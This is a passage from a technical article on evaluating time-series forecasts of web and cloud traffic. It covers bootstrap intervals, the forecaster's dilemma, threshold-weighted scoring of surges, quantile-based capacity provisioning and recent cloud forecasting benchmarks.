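2. Draw 52 weeks at random with replacement, so that some weeks appear twice or more and others not at all.
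3. Compute the average differential of the resampled year.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval.

Drawing single hours would break up the correlation between neighbouring hours and make the interval too narrow, by a factor of about four in the earlier example, where 720 hours were worth 38 independent ones. Drawing whole days keeps the correlation within each day but loses a model's tendency to be weak several days in a row. Longer blocks keep more of the correlation but leave fewer blocks to draw from. A block should cover at least the forecast horizon, and the operator can check whether the interval widens when blocks grow from one day to one week and then two. If the backtest covers many series, each draw should take the same dates from all of them, since a holiday affects them together.

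For the invented year with independent months, we can calculate the result exactly. The number of disturbed months in a resampled year follows a binomial distribution with 12 draws and a probability of 1/4. The 95% interval for the average differential runs from −2 thousand, its value with no disturbed months, to +5 thousand, its value with six. A wins in 16% of resampled years.

Resampling cannot create conditions that were absent from the backtest. If the year had contained no disturbed months, A would lead by exactly 2 thousand in every resampled year. The interval would then have zero width, and it would be wrong for a year with surges.

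### More than two models

If nine models were equally good, testing all 36 pairs at the 5% level would find about two false differences on average. Testing only the best-looking model against a baseline has a similar problem, because the lead of the best of many models is probably partly due to luck. White's "reality check" (2000) uses resampling to estimate how large that lead would be by chance.

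The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, compares models without a baseline. The analyst starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate, usually by resampling blocks of their errors. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the model with the worst relative performance and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. With a 5% test and enough data, the final set contains the best model at least 95% of the time.

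The size of the set shows how well the data can distinguish the models. A set of one means there is a clear winner. A set that keeps every model may mean that the models are equally good or that the test period was too short to separate them. About two thirds of the sets from Monahan and da Silva's rolling-origin backtests kept every model. A model that stays in the set can still have a noticeably higher error than the others, so the operator should check the interval for that gap before choosing the cheapest model in the set.

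### How long a test period must be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, estimated how many forecasts are needed to compare two models. The study simulated pairs of equally accurate models a million times and recorded how far apart their mean squared errors were by chance. Its table gives the ratio of the first model's mean squared error to the second's that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, when the order of the models is fixed beforehand.

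| Correlation between the two models' errors | Correlation of each model's successive errors | 20 forecasts | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

With 20 forecasts, one model's mean squared error often has to be about twice the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. Differences are easier to detect when the models make similar mistakes, because the shared errors cancel, and harder when errors persist over time. Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in mean squared error (about 11% in RMSE) typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant at the 5% level.

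One of Ashley's examples shows how a single event can distort the result of a short test. Two models forecast US wheat consumption over 16 quarters, and one had a 19% lower squared error. A resampling test put the significance level of this difference between 0.3% and 3%. Both models made a very large error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15% and the median significance level was 8%. Ashley recommends plotting the errors before testing them.

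For the web service, a rough estimate of the required length comes from the standard error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differentials and $\delta$ the true gap, the expected statistic reaches 1.96 when the number of independent forecasts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a gap of 0.1 thousand requests and a standard deviation of 1 thousand, the test needs 384 independent forecasts. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, each independent forecast takes 19 hours of data, so the test period must last about ten months. A test of that length would give a significant result only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the test period must be about twice as long, or 20 months.

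These figures assume that conditions stay the same throughout the test. In the invented year, the uncertainty comes mainly from how many disturbed months occur. The monthly differentials have a standard deviation of 6.3 thousand around a gap of 1.5 thousand, so by the same formula the operator would need about 68 months of data, or nearly six years. The traffic would probably have changed by then.

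## Scoring forecasts of rare surges

When surges are rare, the error measure can determine which model scores best. In the invented month below, six of the 720 hours are surge hours. Errors are in hundreds of requests, so model A misses by 2,000 requests in an ordinary hour and by 100,000 in a surge hour.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each of the 714 ordinary hours | 20 | 25 |
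| Error in each of the 6 surge hours | 1,000 | 500 |
| MAE | 28.2 | 29.0 |
| RMSE | 93 | 52 |

A's MAE is (714 × 20 + 6 × 1,000) / 720 = 28.2, which is 3% lower than B's, but B's RMSE is 44% lower than A's. One miss of 1,000 counts as much as 50 misses of 20 under MAE and as much as 2,500 under RMSE. With eight surge hours in the month instead of six, B would also have the lower MAE. B would have the lower RMSE even with only one surge hour every four months.

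The right measure for a service depends on how much harm a large miss does, especially when it leaves too little capacity. The RMSE result also rests on very little evidence, because the six surge hours produce 95% of A's squared error and may all come from one event.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the surge hours rewards exaggeration. A model that forecast a surge for every hour of the month could beat both A and B on those six hours, but it would be useless for the other 714. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem that arises when people judge forecasts only after an extreme event.

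Their simulation of 10,000 outcomes shows how strong the effect is. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster could know, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. The ideal forecast is the knowable part. An uninformed forecast is always zero, the long-run average, and a deliberately biased one adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast.

| Forecast | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
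|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Biased upwards | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The biased forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes are high partly because their unpredictable noise happened to be large and positive. They average about 2.06, of which only 0.69 comes from the predictable part. The ideal forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low on average in these cases, while the biased one is about 1.1 too high.

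Scoring forecasts only on the highest outcomes can favor the wrong forecast, depending on how predictable the outcomes are. When the predictable part of the outcomes is much larger than the noise, the ideal forecast still scores best on the highest outcomes. Scoring only surge hours is therefore most likely to mislead an operator when surges come without warning.

Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the best of four models had parameters and volatility that could change over time. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simple model with fixed parameters looked best. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared less accurate when forecasting the current quarter than when forecasting a year ahead, which makes little sense.

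Researchers disagree about AI weather models partly because of how they select the cases to score. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three such models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and did so by more when a record was broken by a wider margin. They concluded that the models have limited ability to extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect forecast of the average outcome underestimates selected extremes, and does so by more as the selected outcomes become more extreme. They scored AI models that output a full distribution, including cases in which no record was broken. Those models beat the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts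 of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and still give physics-based models the advantage on record-breaking events, but they call that evidence narrow and attribute some of the disagreement in the field to case selection.

### Choosing cases without looking at the outcome

Grouping errors by outcome causes the same bias even when the groups cover every case. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses the example of a supermarket that forecasts the average sales of each product. Sales can't be negative, so any chance of a sale makes the forecast positive. Forecasts for products that sold nothing on a given day therefore look too high, even if they are calibrated. Forecasts for the best-selling products look too low, because that group tends to include products that sold more than expected.

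Tichy's remedy is to group cases by forecast and compare each group's average outcome with its average forecast. Suppose the web service's model forecast 80 to 100 thousand requests per hour for 100 hours, averaging 90 thousand. If those hours averaged 70 thousand requests, the model's high forecasts are too high on average. The comparison is fair because the operator could have picked out the same hours in advance.

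Grouping by forecast is less safe when two models compete, as Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows with an invented weather agency. The agency wants to know which of two systems forecasts heavy rain better, and it considers scoring only some hours by squared error. Each selection rule leaves room for manipulation:

| Hours scored | How a system can gain |
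|---|---|
| At least 20 mm of rain fell | Always forecast the average of the heavy-rain outcomes |
| Either system forecast at least 20 mm | Forecast exactly 20 mm whenever that is likely to beat the rival's forecast |
| System A forecast at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9 mm, so no comparison takes place |

An analyst who tries many model settings and keeps the one with the best score will find the same loopholes by accident. It is safer to group hours by a condition that neither model can influence, such as a scheduled promotion, unusually high traffic at the forecast origin, or a high forecast from a separate baseline.

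Studies often group forecasts by outcome. *ModelRadar* (2025) compares models separately on normal and anomalous observations. The neural model AutoNHITS was best on the normal ones, but several others, including a version of exponential smoothing, did better on the anomalous ones. Those models may be more robust, or they may simply produce more extreme forecasts. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026), which covers forecasts several weeks ahead, reports errors 13–25% lower than its comparison system's on 60 cases of extreme rain or snow. It states that these results are conditional on an extreme having happened. Across all dates, the model's skill at forecasting precipitation events was much weaker after the first week.

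### A score for the upper tail

A better approach scores every hour but counts only the part of the forecast that concerns surges. It starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the gap between a predictive distribution and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a forecast that gives a single number with certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

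Multiplying the CRPS by zero for ordinary outcomes would make it improper and bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) instead put the weight inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

The usual choice is $w(z) = 1$ above a threshold $r$ and 0 below it. This threshold-weighted score remains proper because the weight does not depend on the outcome.

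Suppose one in ten of the service's newsletters causes a surge to 160 thousand requests at noon, and the others leave noon traffic at 60 thousand. With a threshold of 100 thousand, only the range from 100 to 160 thousand contributes to the score. A forecast that gives the surge a 10% probability has $F(z) = 0.9$ throughout that range, so it scores 0.1² × 60 = 0.6 if the surge does not come and 0.9² × 60 = 48.6 if it does.

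| Stated chance of a surge | Score without a surge | Score with a surge | Average over all newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 48.6 | 0.6 | 43.8 |

The alarmist forecast of 90% looks best when only surge days are scored. Over all newsletters, the honest 10% forecast scores better, but only narrowly, because nobody can tell which newsletter will cause the surge. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the weighted score also restored the correct ranking of the forecasts on the highest 5% of values. The ideal forecast scored 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the biased one 0.575, where lower is better.

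Van Velthoven and colleagues use an easy way to compute the weighted score: they replace every value below the threshold with the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. The operator should set the threshold before the test, from training data or server capacity. Two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same weighted score, so the operator still needs the ordinary CRPS to score forecasts of everyday traffic.

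A model can get a good weighted score without forecasting surges well. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared two-day forecasts of record heat from the AI model WeatherNext 2 with those from ECMWF's ensemble. The AI model's weighted score was 20.8% better, but about 99% of that advantage came from cases in which no record was broken. In the cases in which a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse. Giving little probability to events that do not happen is a skill, but an operator who worries about missed surges will want to see how much surge hours and other hours each contribute to the score. The operator can calculate the two contributions by summing the weighted score separately over surge hours and all other hours, then dividing each sum by the total number of hours.

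### Point forecasts

Many models output only a single number for each hour. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to focus the evaluation of such forecasts on extremes without running into the dilemma. Taggart later found a way by splitting a standard error measure into parts, one for each range of values. The parts add up to the original measure, and honest forecasts do best on each part.

For absolute error, the part above a threshold $a$ is simply the error after clipping:

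$$S_a(x, y) = \big|\max(x, a) - \max(y, a)\big|$$

where $x$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome. Clipping works in the same way for the pinball loss of a quantile forecast. For squared error, the part above the threshold is

$$S_a(x, y) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < a,\; y < a \\ (x-y)^2 & x \ge a,\; y \ge a \\ (y-a)^2 & x < a \le y \\ (x-a)^2 + 2(x-a)(a-y) & y < a \le x \end{cases}$$

The table applies both formulas to the web service with a threshold of 100 thousand requests.

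| Hour | Forecast | Actual | Absolute part | Squared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Surge, partly forecast | 130 | 160 | 30 | 900 |
| Surge, missed | 60 | 160 | 60 | 3,600 |
| False alarm | 130 | 60 | 30 | 3,300 |

In one of Taggart's simulations, two systems had nearly equal mean squared errors over 10,000 cases, 4.14 and 4.02. The first system's error split into 3.53 above the threshold and 0.61 below it, and the second's into 1.36 and 2.65. Taggart suggests using the first system when both forecasts are below the threshold and the second when both are above it. Averaging them is an option when they fall on opposite sides. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) reports that meteorologists forecast temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error.

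These scores can separate models only if their forecasts sometimes cross the threshold. Most models that forecast the median will miss every unannounced surge and receive the same penalty, because such surges rarely have a 50% chance of happening. The operator learns more from a forecast of a high quantile. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes another option, which is to convert each model's point forecasts into distributions with the same statistical method and then apply the weighted score. This measures only a model's potential, because the conversion removes biases that the raw forecasts would have in use.

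### What the weighted scores cannot do

Weighted scores do not make a short test period more informative. Lerch and colleagues ran Diebold–Mariano tests on simulated forecasts and found that weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at detecting real differences. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps to explain why. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the outcomes, so leaving out the ordinary ones discards evidence. Differences between models on the US economic data were also usually less significant under the weighted score.

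Very high thresholds can even favour the worse model. In another experiment, 100 outcomes came from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. One forecast gave extremes too little probability, and the other was closer to the true distribution. As the threshold rose, tests based on the weighted score favoured the better forecast less often and the worse one more often. When no outcome exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast puts above it, so the forecast that puts less there scores better.

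If the operator sets the threshold at 200,000 requests and traffic never gets that high during the backtest, the model that assigns such a surge zero probability will score best. A lower threshold that several separate surges exceeded gives a more reliable comparison. The number of separate events matters more than the number of hours. At their most extreme heat threshold, Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same spell of weather.

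### False alarms

Operators often turn a forecast into a warning, for example whenever the 0.9 quantile exceeds 100,000 requests. Suppose a model gives 12 warnings in a year with six surges, and five of the warnings are correct. It catches 83% of the surges, but only 42% of its warnings are correct. The critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, is 5 / (5 + 1 + 7) = 0.38.

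A lower warning level catches more surges but causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison sets each model's level to produce the same number of false alarms. Lerch and colleagues warn that standard measures based on counts of caught surges and false alarms tend towards trivial values as events become rarer. Average error is a poor substitute for these measures. In one study reviewed by Messori and colleagues, the AI model GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for rainfall in Bangladesh one to three days ahead, but for extreme rain it had a higher share of false alarms and a lower critical success index than two physics-based models.

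Hour-by-hour scoring can penalize a mistimed surge forecast twice. Suppose a model forecasts a surge from 60 thousand to 160 thousand at 11:00, but the surge arrives at noon. The model is 100 thousand too high at 11:00 and 100 thousand too low at noon. A model that forecast 60 thousand throughout is wrong only at noon, so it has the lower MAE and RMSE, although it gave no warning. Messori and colleagues describe this "double penalty" as a reason RMSE rewards overly smooth forecasts. The operator can avoid it by counting a warning as correct if the surge comes within a tolerance fixed before the test, such as two hours.

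The occurrence ratio of Van Velthoven and colleagues is a quick check for exaggerated probabilities. It divides the average forecast probability of exceeding the threshold by the share of cases that exceeded it. If the web service's hourly surge probabilities add up to 12 over a month with six surge hours, the ratio is 2. At the most extreme heat threshold, ECMWF's ensemble had a ratio of 8.3, and the four AI models ranged from 0.64 to 2.5. A model can have a ratio near 1 and still be wrong if its probabilities are too high on quiet days and too low before surges.

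### Surges after the origin

A surge may start after the forecast origin, be under way at the origin, or have already ended. Each case tests a different forecasting ability, and an average over all forecasts mixes the three cases.

If nothing at the forecast origin signals a coming surge, a model can allow for it only by widening its prediction interval. With six surge hours in 720, a random hour has a 0.8% chance of being in a surge. A calibrated 0.99 quantile therefore stays within the range of ordinary traffic, and only a higher quantile, such as 0.995, reaches surge levels. To test whether a model allows for surges, the operator should compute the threshold-weighted score over all origins, because scoring only the windows that turned out to contain a surge would select them by outcome.

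Some surges that look random are predictable. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) shows two cloud-computing series in which the pretrained model TTM failed to predict large spikes that recurred regularly. A small additional model fitted to each series predicted them well. Before treating a service's surges as unpredictable, the operator should check whether they recur at particular times or dates.

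### Surges under way at the origin

Once a surge has started, the test should measure how quickly the model adjusts. The operator can safely select these cases and use ordinary error measures, because high traffic is already visible at the forecast origin. The selection rule must use only data up to the origin, for example "traffic is at least 1.5 times its usual level for this hour". Some selected cases will turn out to be lasting rises, and they belong in the test because the model could not have distinguished them from temporary surges at the origin.

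The best forecast during a surge depends on how long surges usually last. Suppose a surge adds 100 thousand requests and has a one-in-six chance of ending in each hour. The chance that it is still going after $h$ hours is $(5/6)^h$, which is 58% after three hours, 48% after four and 11% after twelve. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error includes the full 100 thousand for the first three hours and none of it afterwards. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error includes 83 thousand after one hour, 58 thousand after three and 11 thousand after twelve. The operator should therefore report the error separately for each hour after the origin, using the measure each model is designed to minimise.

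Unusual values near the forecast origin disproportionately affect many models. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that an ARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past values, with the largest weights on the most recent ones, so a recent outlier can severely distort it. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark that inserts faults into a model's input, places some of them near recent changes because a fault in a flat stretch barely alters the forecast.

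Feeding a model's recent errors back into it can help it adjust faster. *TEFL* (2026) tested this on three datasets with added shocks that faded over 192 time steps. Average error fell by 8.7% to 13.4%. But the models also trained on data with these shocks, which all had the same length and shape, so the gain may be smaller when surges vary.

### Surges already in the history

The seasonal naive forecast repeats a surge a day or a week later, and more complex models can also keep forecasting a surge after it ends. *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition* (2024) calls this the "carry-over" effect and reduces it by processing demand peaks separately from ordinary sales. In retail forecasts, this cut the loss of accuracy after peaks by 4.5% and improved accuracy at the peaks by 3.9%. The improvements reached 30% for the products that promotions and holidays affected most.

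Pretrained models also vary in how they handle past outliers. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) added outliers to the context windows of two Amazon models. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts got steadily worse as the outliers grew. Chronos, which sorts values into a fixed set of levels, handled a few small outliers better, but its results varied more and it sometimes forecast an outlier.

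A model can remove the effects of past events from a series before it forecasts. In *Lift Out, Kick In*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each type of event raises or lowers the series, divide that effect out of the history, forecast from the adjusted history, and multiply the effect back in for scheduled future events. If a promotion doubles traffic, the method halves the traffic of past promotion days and doubles the forecast for the next one. On five datasets, including ride-hailing, retail and bike rental, its MAE was 2.2–11.7% lower than that of the best competing method. It works only for events with known dates.

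To measure carry-over, the operator can run each model twice from the same origin, once with the real history and once with the surge replaced by normal traffic. Suppose traffic on Tuesday surged to 100 thousand above normal, and the model forecasts 75 thousand for Wednesday noon with the surge in its history and 60 thousand without it. The model has then carried over 15% of the surge. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a surge can be the first sign of a new weekly event, but a model that repeats most of every surge will cause many false alarms.

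### Recovery time

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks of time-series foundation models should measure "time to recovery", how quickly a model adapts after an outside intervention, instead of zero-shot accuracy. The simplest version counts the hours until the error returns to its pre-surge level. This number can mislead on its own. In the example below, a surge adds 100,000 requests to each of six hours on a Tuesday, and three simple methods forecast one day ahead from then on.

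| Method | Extra requests forecast per affected hour | Hours affected | Total extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same hour yesterday | 100 thousand | 6 hours on Wednesday | 600 thousand |
| Copy the same hour last week | 100 thousand | 6 hours the next Tuesday | 600 thousand |
| Average the same hour over 21 days | 4.8 thousand | 6 hours a day for 21 days | 600 thousand |

All three methods forecast the same total number of requests that never arrive. The 21-day average takes longest to recover, but its forecast is never far off. The method that copies last week seems to recover at once because its error is normal on Wednesday, but it forecasts a false surge six days later. A recovery test should therefore count a model as recovered only after its error has stayed normal for at least a full week.

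*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) similarly recommends reporting recovery time, remaining error and total excess error separately. It studies algorithms that infer a decision-maker's goals from past decisions. In one benchmark, the error after a shock fell below its initial peak, but full recovery was slow. In another, the error was still above its initial peak when the 200-step test ended. For the web service, the largest false surge matters when the operator decides how many servers to run in a given hour, and the total matters for the month's bill.

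## Server and cloud traffic: accuracy under bursts and the cost of errors

A web service's operator uses traffic forecasts to decide how many machines to run, and has to decide before the traffic arrives because new machines take time to start. *BACC* (2026) describes a scaling system that accounts for this delay. If machines take 10 minutes to start and the system decides every 30 minutes, each decision affects minutes 11 to 40, so the system sets capacity for the highest forecast in that period.

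### The best quantile to provision

A shortage usually costs much more than idle capacity, because it can bring lost sales and contractual penalties. Let $c_w$ be the cost of capacity for a thousand requests that nobody uses, and $c_s$ the cost of being a thousand requests short. With capacity $q$ and demand $y$, the operator pays

$$C(q, y) = c_s \max(y - q, 0) + c_w \max(q - y, 0)$$

Suppose the operator adds one small unit of capacity. With probability $F(q)$, demand is below $q$, and the unit sits idle and costs $c_w$. Otherwise it saves $c_s$. Adding capacity pays as long as $c_s(1 - F(q))$ is larger than $c_w F(q)$, so the cheapest capacity $q^*$ is where the two are equal:

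$$F(q^*) = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_w}$$

If a shortage costs nine times as much as waste, the right-hand side is 0.9, so the operator should provision for the 90th percentile of demand. In the following example, demand at noon is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50,000 and 70,000 requests, and each thousand requests costs $1 if wasted and $9 if short.

| Capacity (thousands) | Chance of a shortage | Average shortage | Average waste | Average cost |
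|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (median) | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | $25 |
| 64 | 30% | 0.9 | 4.9 | $13 |
| 68 (90th percentile) | 10% | 0.1 | 8.1 | $9 |
| 70 | 0% | 0 | 10 | $10 |

The median has the lowest expected absolute error, but provisioning it costs nearly three times as much as provisioning the 90th percentile.

Dividing the cost by $c_s + c_w$ and writing $\tau$ for $c_s/(c_s + c_w)$ gives the pinball loss:

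$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \tau \max(y - q, 0) + (1 - \tau)\max(q - y, 0)$$

An operator who knows the cost ratio can therefore rank models by pinball loss at the matching quantile and get the same ranking as by cost. *A simple and effective predictive resource scaling heuristic for large-scale cloud applications* (2020) applies this result to fleets of servers. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) explains the equivalent in inventory research, the "newsvendor" problem, in which a seller must choose how many newspapers to buy before knowing the day's demand.

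The best quantile depends on how often demand exceeds capacity, not on how far. If surges fill six hours of a 720-hour month, paying for surge capacity all month makes sense only if an hour of shortage costs more than 119 times as much as an hour of unused capacity (714 unused hours / 6 surge hours). For most services, accepting some failures in unannounced surges or adding machines once a surge begins is cheaper.

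The best quantile to provision depends on the cost structure. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (2026) also includes a price $c$ for each unit the operator adds. For a single period, the best quantile is $(c_s - c)/(c_s + c_w)$, where $c_s$ is the cost of a unit of shortage and $c_w$ is the cost of an idle unit. This is 0.8 if adding a unit costs as much as leaving it idle and a shortage costs nine times as much. Some contracts count any shortage during a day, however small, as a failure. An operator who provisions the 0.9 quantile of each hour would meet such a contract on only 8% of days (0.9²⁴) if the hours were independent, and would do better to provision for a high quantile of the day's maximum.

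### The Huawei study and its successors

*Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, February 2025) tested six pretrained models on requests to Huawei's serverless cloud, which runs small programs on demand. The data were 50 series from four data centres, counted in five-minute intervals over 30 days. Each model read the last 520 values, about 43 hours, and forecast the next 30, 96 or 336 steps (2.5, 8 or 28 hours). The MASE at the longest horizon was as follows.

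| Data centre | Seasonal naive | VisionTS | TTM | Moirai | TimesFM | Chronos | Mamba4Cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| D2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| D3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| D4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Seasonal naive beat all six models on every dataset at every horizon. A linear model, refitted every 200 steps, also did well but lost to VisionTS in five of the twelve comparisons.

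Some forecasts were erratic. In one example, Moirai made reasonable forecasts from two origins ten minutes apart but a chaotic one from the origin between them, although the context had hardly changed. Several models missed a daily spike clearly visible in their context. VisionTS, which was trained on images rather than time series, did best of the six because it nearly copied the seasonal naive forecast. The two forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 on the first dataset.

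The test by Toner and colleagues favored the seasonal naive forecast. They left out highly random series, and their 43-hour context covered less than two daily cycles, which gives a pretrained model little evidence that a pattern repeats. They also used the "tiny" version of Chronos and the "small" version of Moirai. The results were still relevant to cloud providers at the time, because providers often have to forecast for programs with little history.

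Developers have since replaced these models, and the newer ones beat simple baselines on cloud data. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, May 2025) introduced BOOM, a benchmark from the monitoring company Datadog with 2,807 series of measurements such as processor use, error rates and request counts, about 350 million data points in all. Many of the series are flat for long stretches and then spike. With the error of seasonal naive set to 1, Datadog's own model Toto had an error of 0.617, Moirai 0.710, TimesFM 2.0 0.725, Chronos-Bolt 0.726 and an automatically configured ARIMA 0.824. VisionTS had an error of 0.988, as expected of a model that copies seasonal naive.

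Datadog built both the benchmark and the winning model, and trained the model partly on its own monitoring data. The test data came from a separate staging environment, where engineers try out software before release, so the training data did not include the test series. It probably included similar ones, though, which helps explain the model's lead.

*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reported newer results in June 2026 for five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The largest had an average rank of 3.88 on BOOM by CRPS, compared with 6.94 for the first Toto and 7.39 for Chronos-2. Even the smallest, at 7.17, was slightly ahead of Chronos-2, which has about 120 million parameters. Khwaja and colleagues write that classical methods still have advantages in the tails and when the regime changes, both of which matter for capacity.

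Newer models also did better on Huawei's data. In June 2026, *CloudCons* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) tested models on a different set of Huawei traces and measured a MASE of 0.752 for Chronos-2 and 0.789 for TimesFM 2.5, against 0.987 for exponential smoothing and 1.027 for ARIMA. These numbers are not directly comparable with those of the 2025 study because the series, horizons and scaling differ, but a pretrained model is no longer a poor first choice for cloud traffic.

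### Alipay's traffic in eight groups

QuitoBench, the Alipay benchmark of March 2026, addresses which kinds of traffic are hard to forecast. Xue and colleagues scored each series from 0 to 1 on three features:

- Trend strength measures how much of the variation, once the seasonal pattern is removed, comes from a slow drift and not from noise.
- Seasonality strength does the same for the daily cycle, once the trend is removed.
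- Forecastability measures how far the signal's energy is concentrated in a few frequencies. A pure daily wave would score close to 1 and random noise close to 0.

A score above 0.4 counts as high, so there are eight combinations. The benchmark draws about 160 series from each, which keeps a common type of series from dominating the average. Each value is the highest one-second reading in its ten-minute or one-hour interval, so the models forecast peaks, which capacity planners need.

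The table gives the MAE, on a common scale, for the average of all ten models and for the best model in each family. CrossFormer is a neural network with about a million parameters that Xue and colleagues trained on the Alipay data, and Chronos-2 is pretrained.

| Trend | Seasonality | Forecastability | All ten models | CrossFormer | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 0.205 | 0.165 | 0.163 |
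| Low | Low | High | 0.220 | 0.154 | 0.207 |
| Low | High | High | 0.299 | 0.199 | 0.197 |
| Low | High | Low | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.235 |
| High | Low | High | 0.376 | 0.180 | 0.349 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.456 | 0.370 | 0.397 |
| High | High | Low | 0.478 | 0.356 | 0.353 |
| High | Low | Low | 0.749 | 0.600 | 0.628 |

The average error in the hardest group is 3.64 times that in the easiest. CrossFormer's errors alone differ by a factor of 3.9, so weak baselines do not explain the gap. Forecastability matters most, with an average error of 0.278 where it is high and 0.505 where it is low.

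Xue and colleagues write that pretrained models perform best in six of the eight groups. But in their comparison of the two leading models, the pretrained Chronos-2 does better only in the four groups with high seasonality, by less than 2% in each. CrossFormer does better in the four with low seasonality, and its error is 48% lower in the one with high trend and high forecastability.

The lead of the pretrained models at longer context windows comes mostly from their own improvement. From 96 to 576 steps, their MAE falls by 44%, while that of the trained networks falls by 15%:

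| Context (steps) | Pretrained models | Networks trained on Alipay data |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.455 | 0.343 |
| 576 | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| 1,024 | 0.245 | 0.299 |

Most of the series use ten-minute intervals, so 96 steps cover only 16 hours. A pretrained model with that context gets less than a full day of the series, while the trained networks learned Alipay's daily pattern from earlier data. A context of 576 steps covers four days. The same reasoning may explain part of the Huawei result. Operators should therefore choose the context window by the number of cycles it contains.

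CrossFormer's advantage depends on having a lot of training data. Its error fell from 0.725 to 0.248 as Xue and colleagues increased the training set from ten thousand to 100 million values. A new service with a few weeks of history is closer to the smaller training set. The benchmark's tests cover only 23 days. They also score only point forecasts, so they don't show how well these models forecast the 90th percentile.

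### Whether the most accurate model makes the best decisions

In CloudCons, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 14 models forecast the processor use of virtual machines, and four packing methods then place the virtual machines on as few physical machines as the forecasts allow. The benchmark uses the actual load to measure utilisation (the share of capacity in use) and the violation rate (the share of time steps in which demand exceeds a machine's capacity). The data come from Huawei, Microsoft Azure and two clusters of Google's Borg system.

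A model can lower its violation rate by forecasting too high and leaving machines underused, so a fair comparison needs equal utilisation. For each dataset, the table compares a classical and a pretrained model at nearly the same utilisation.

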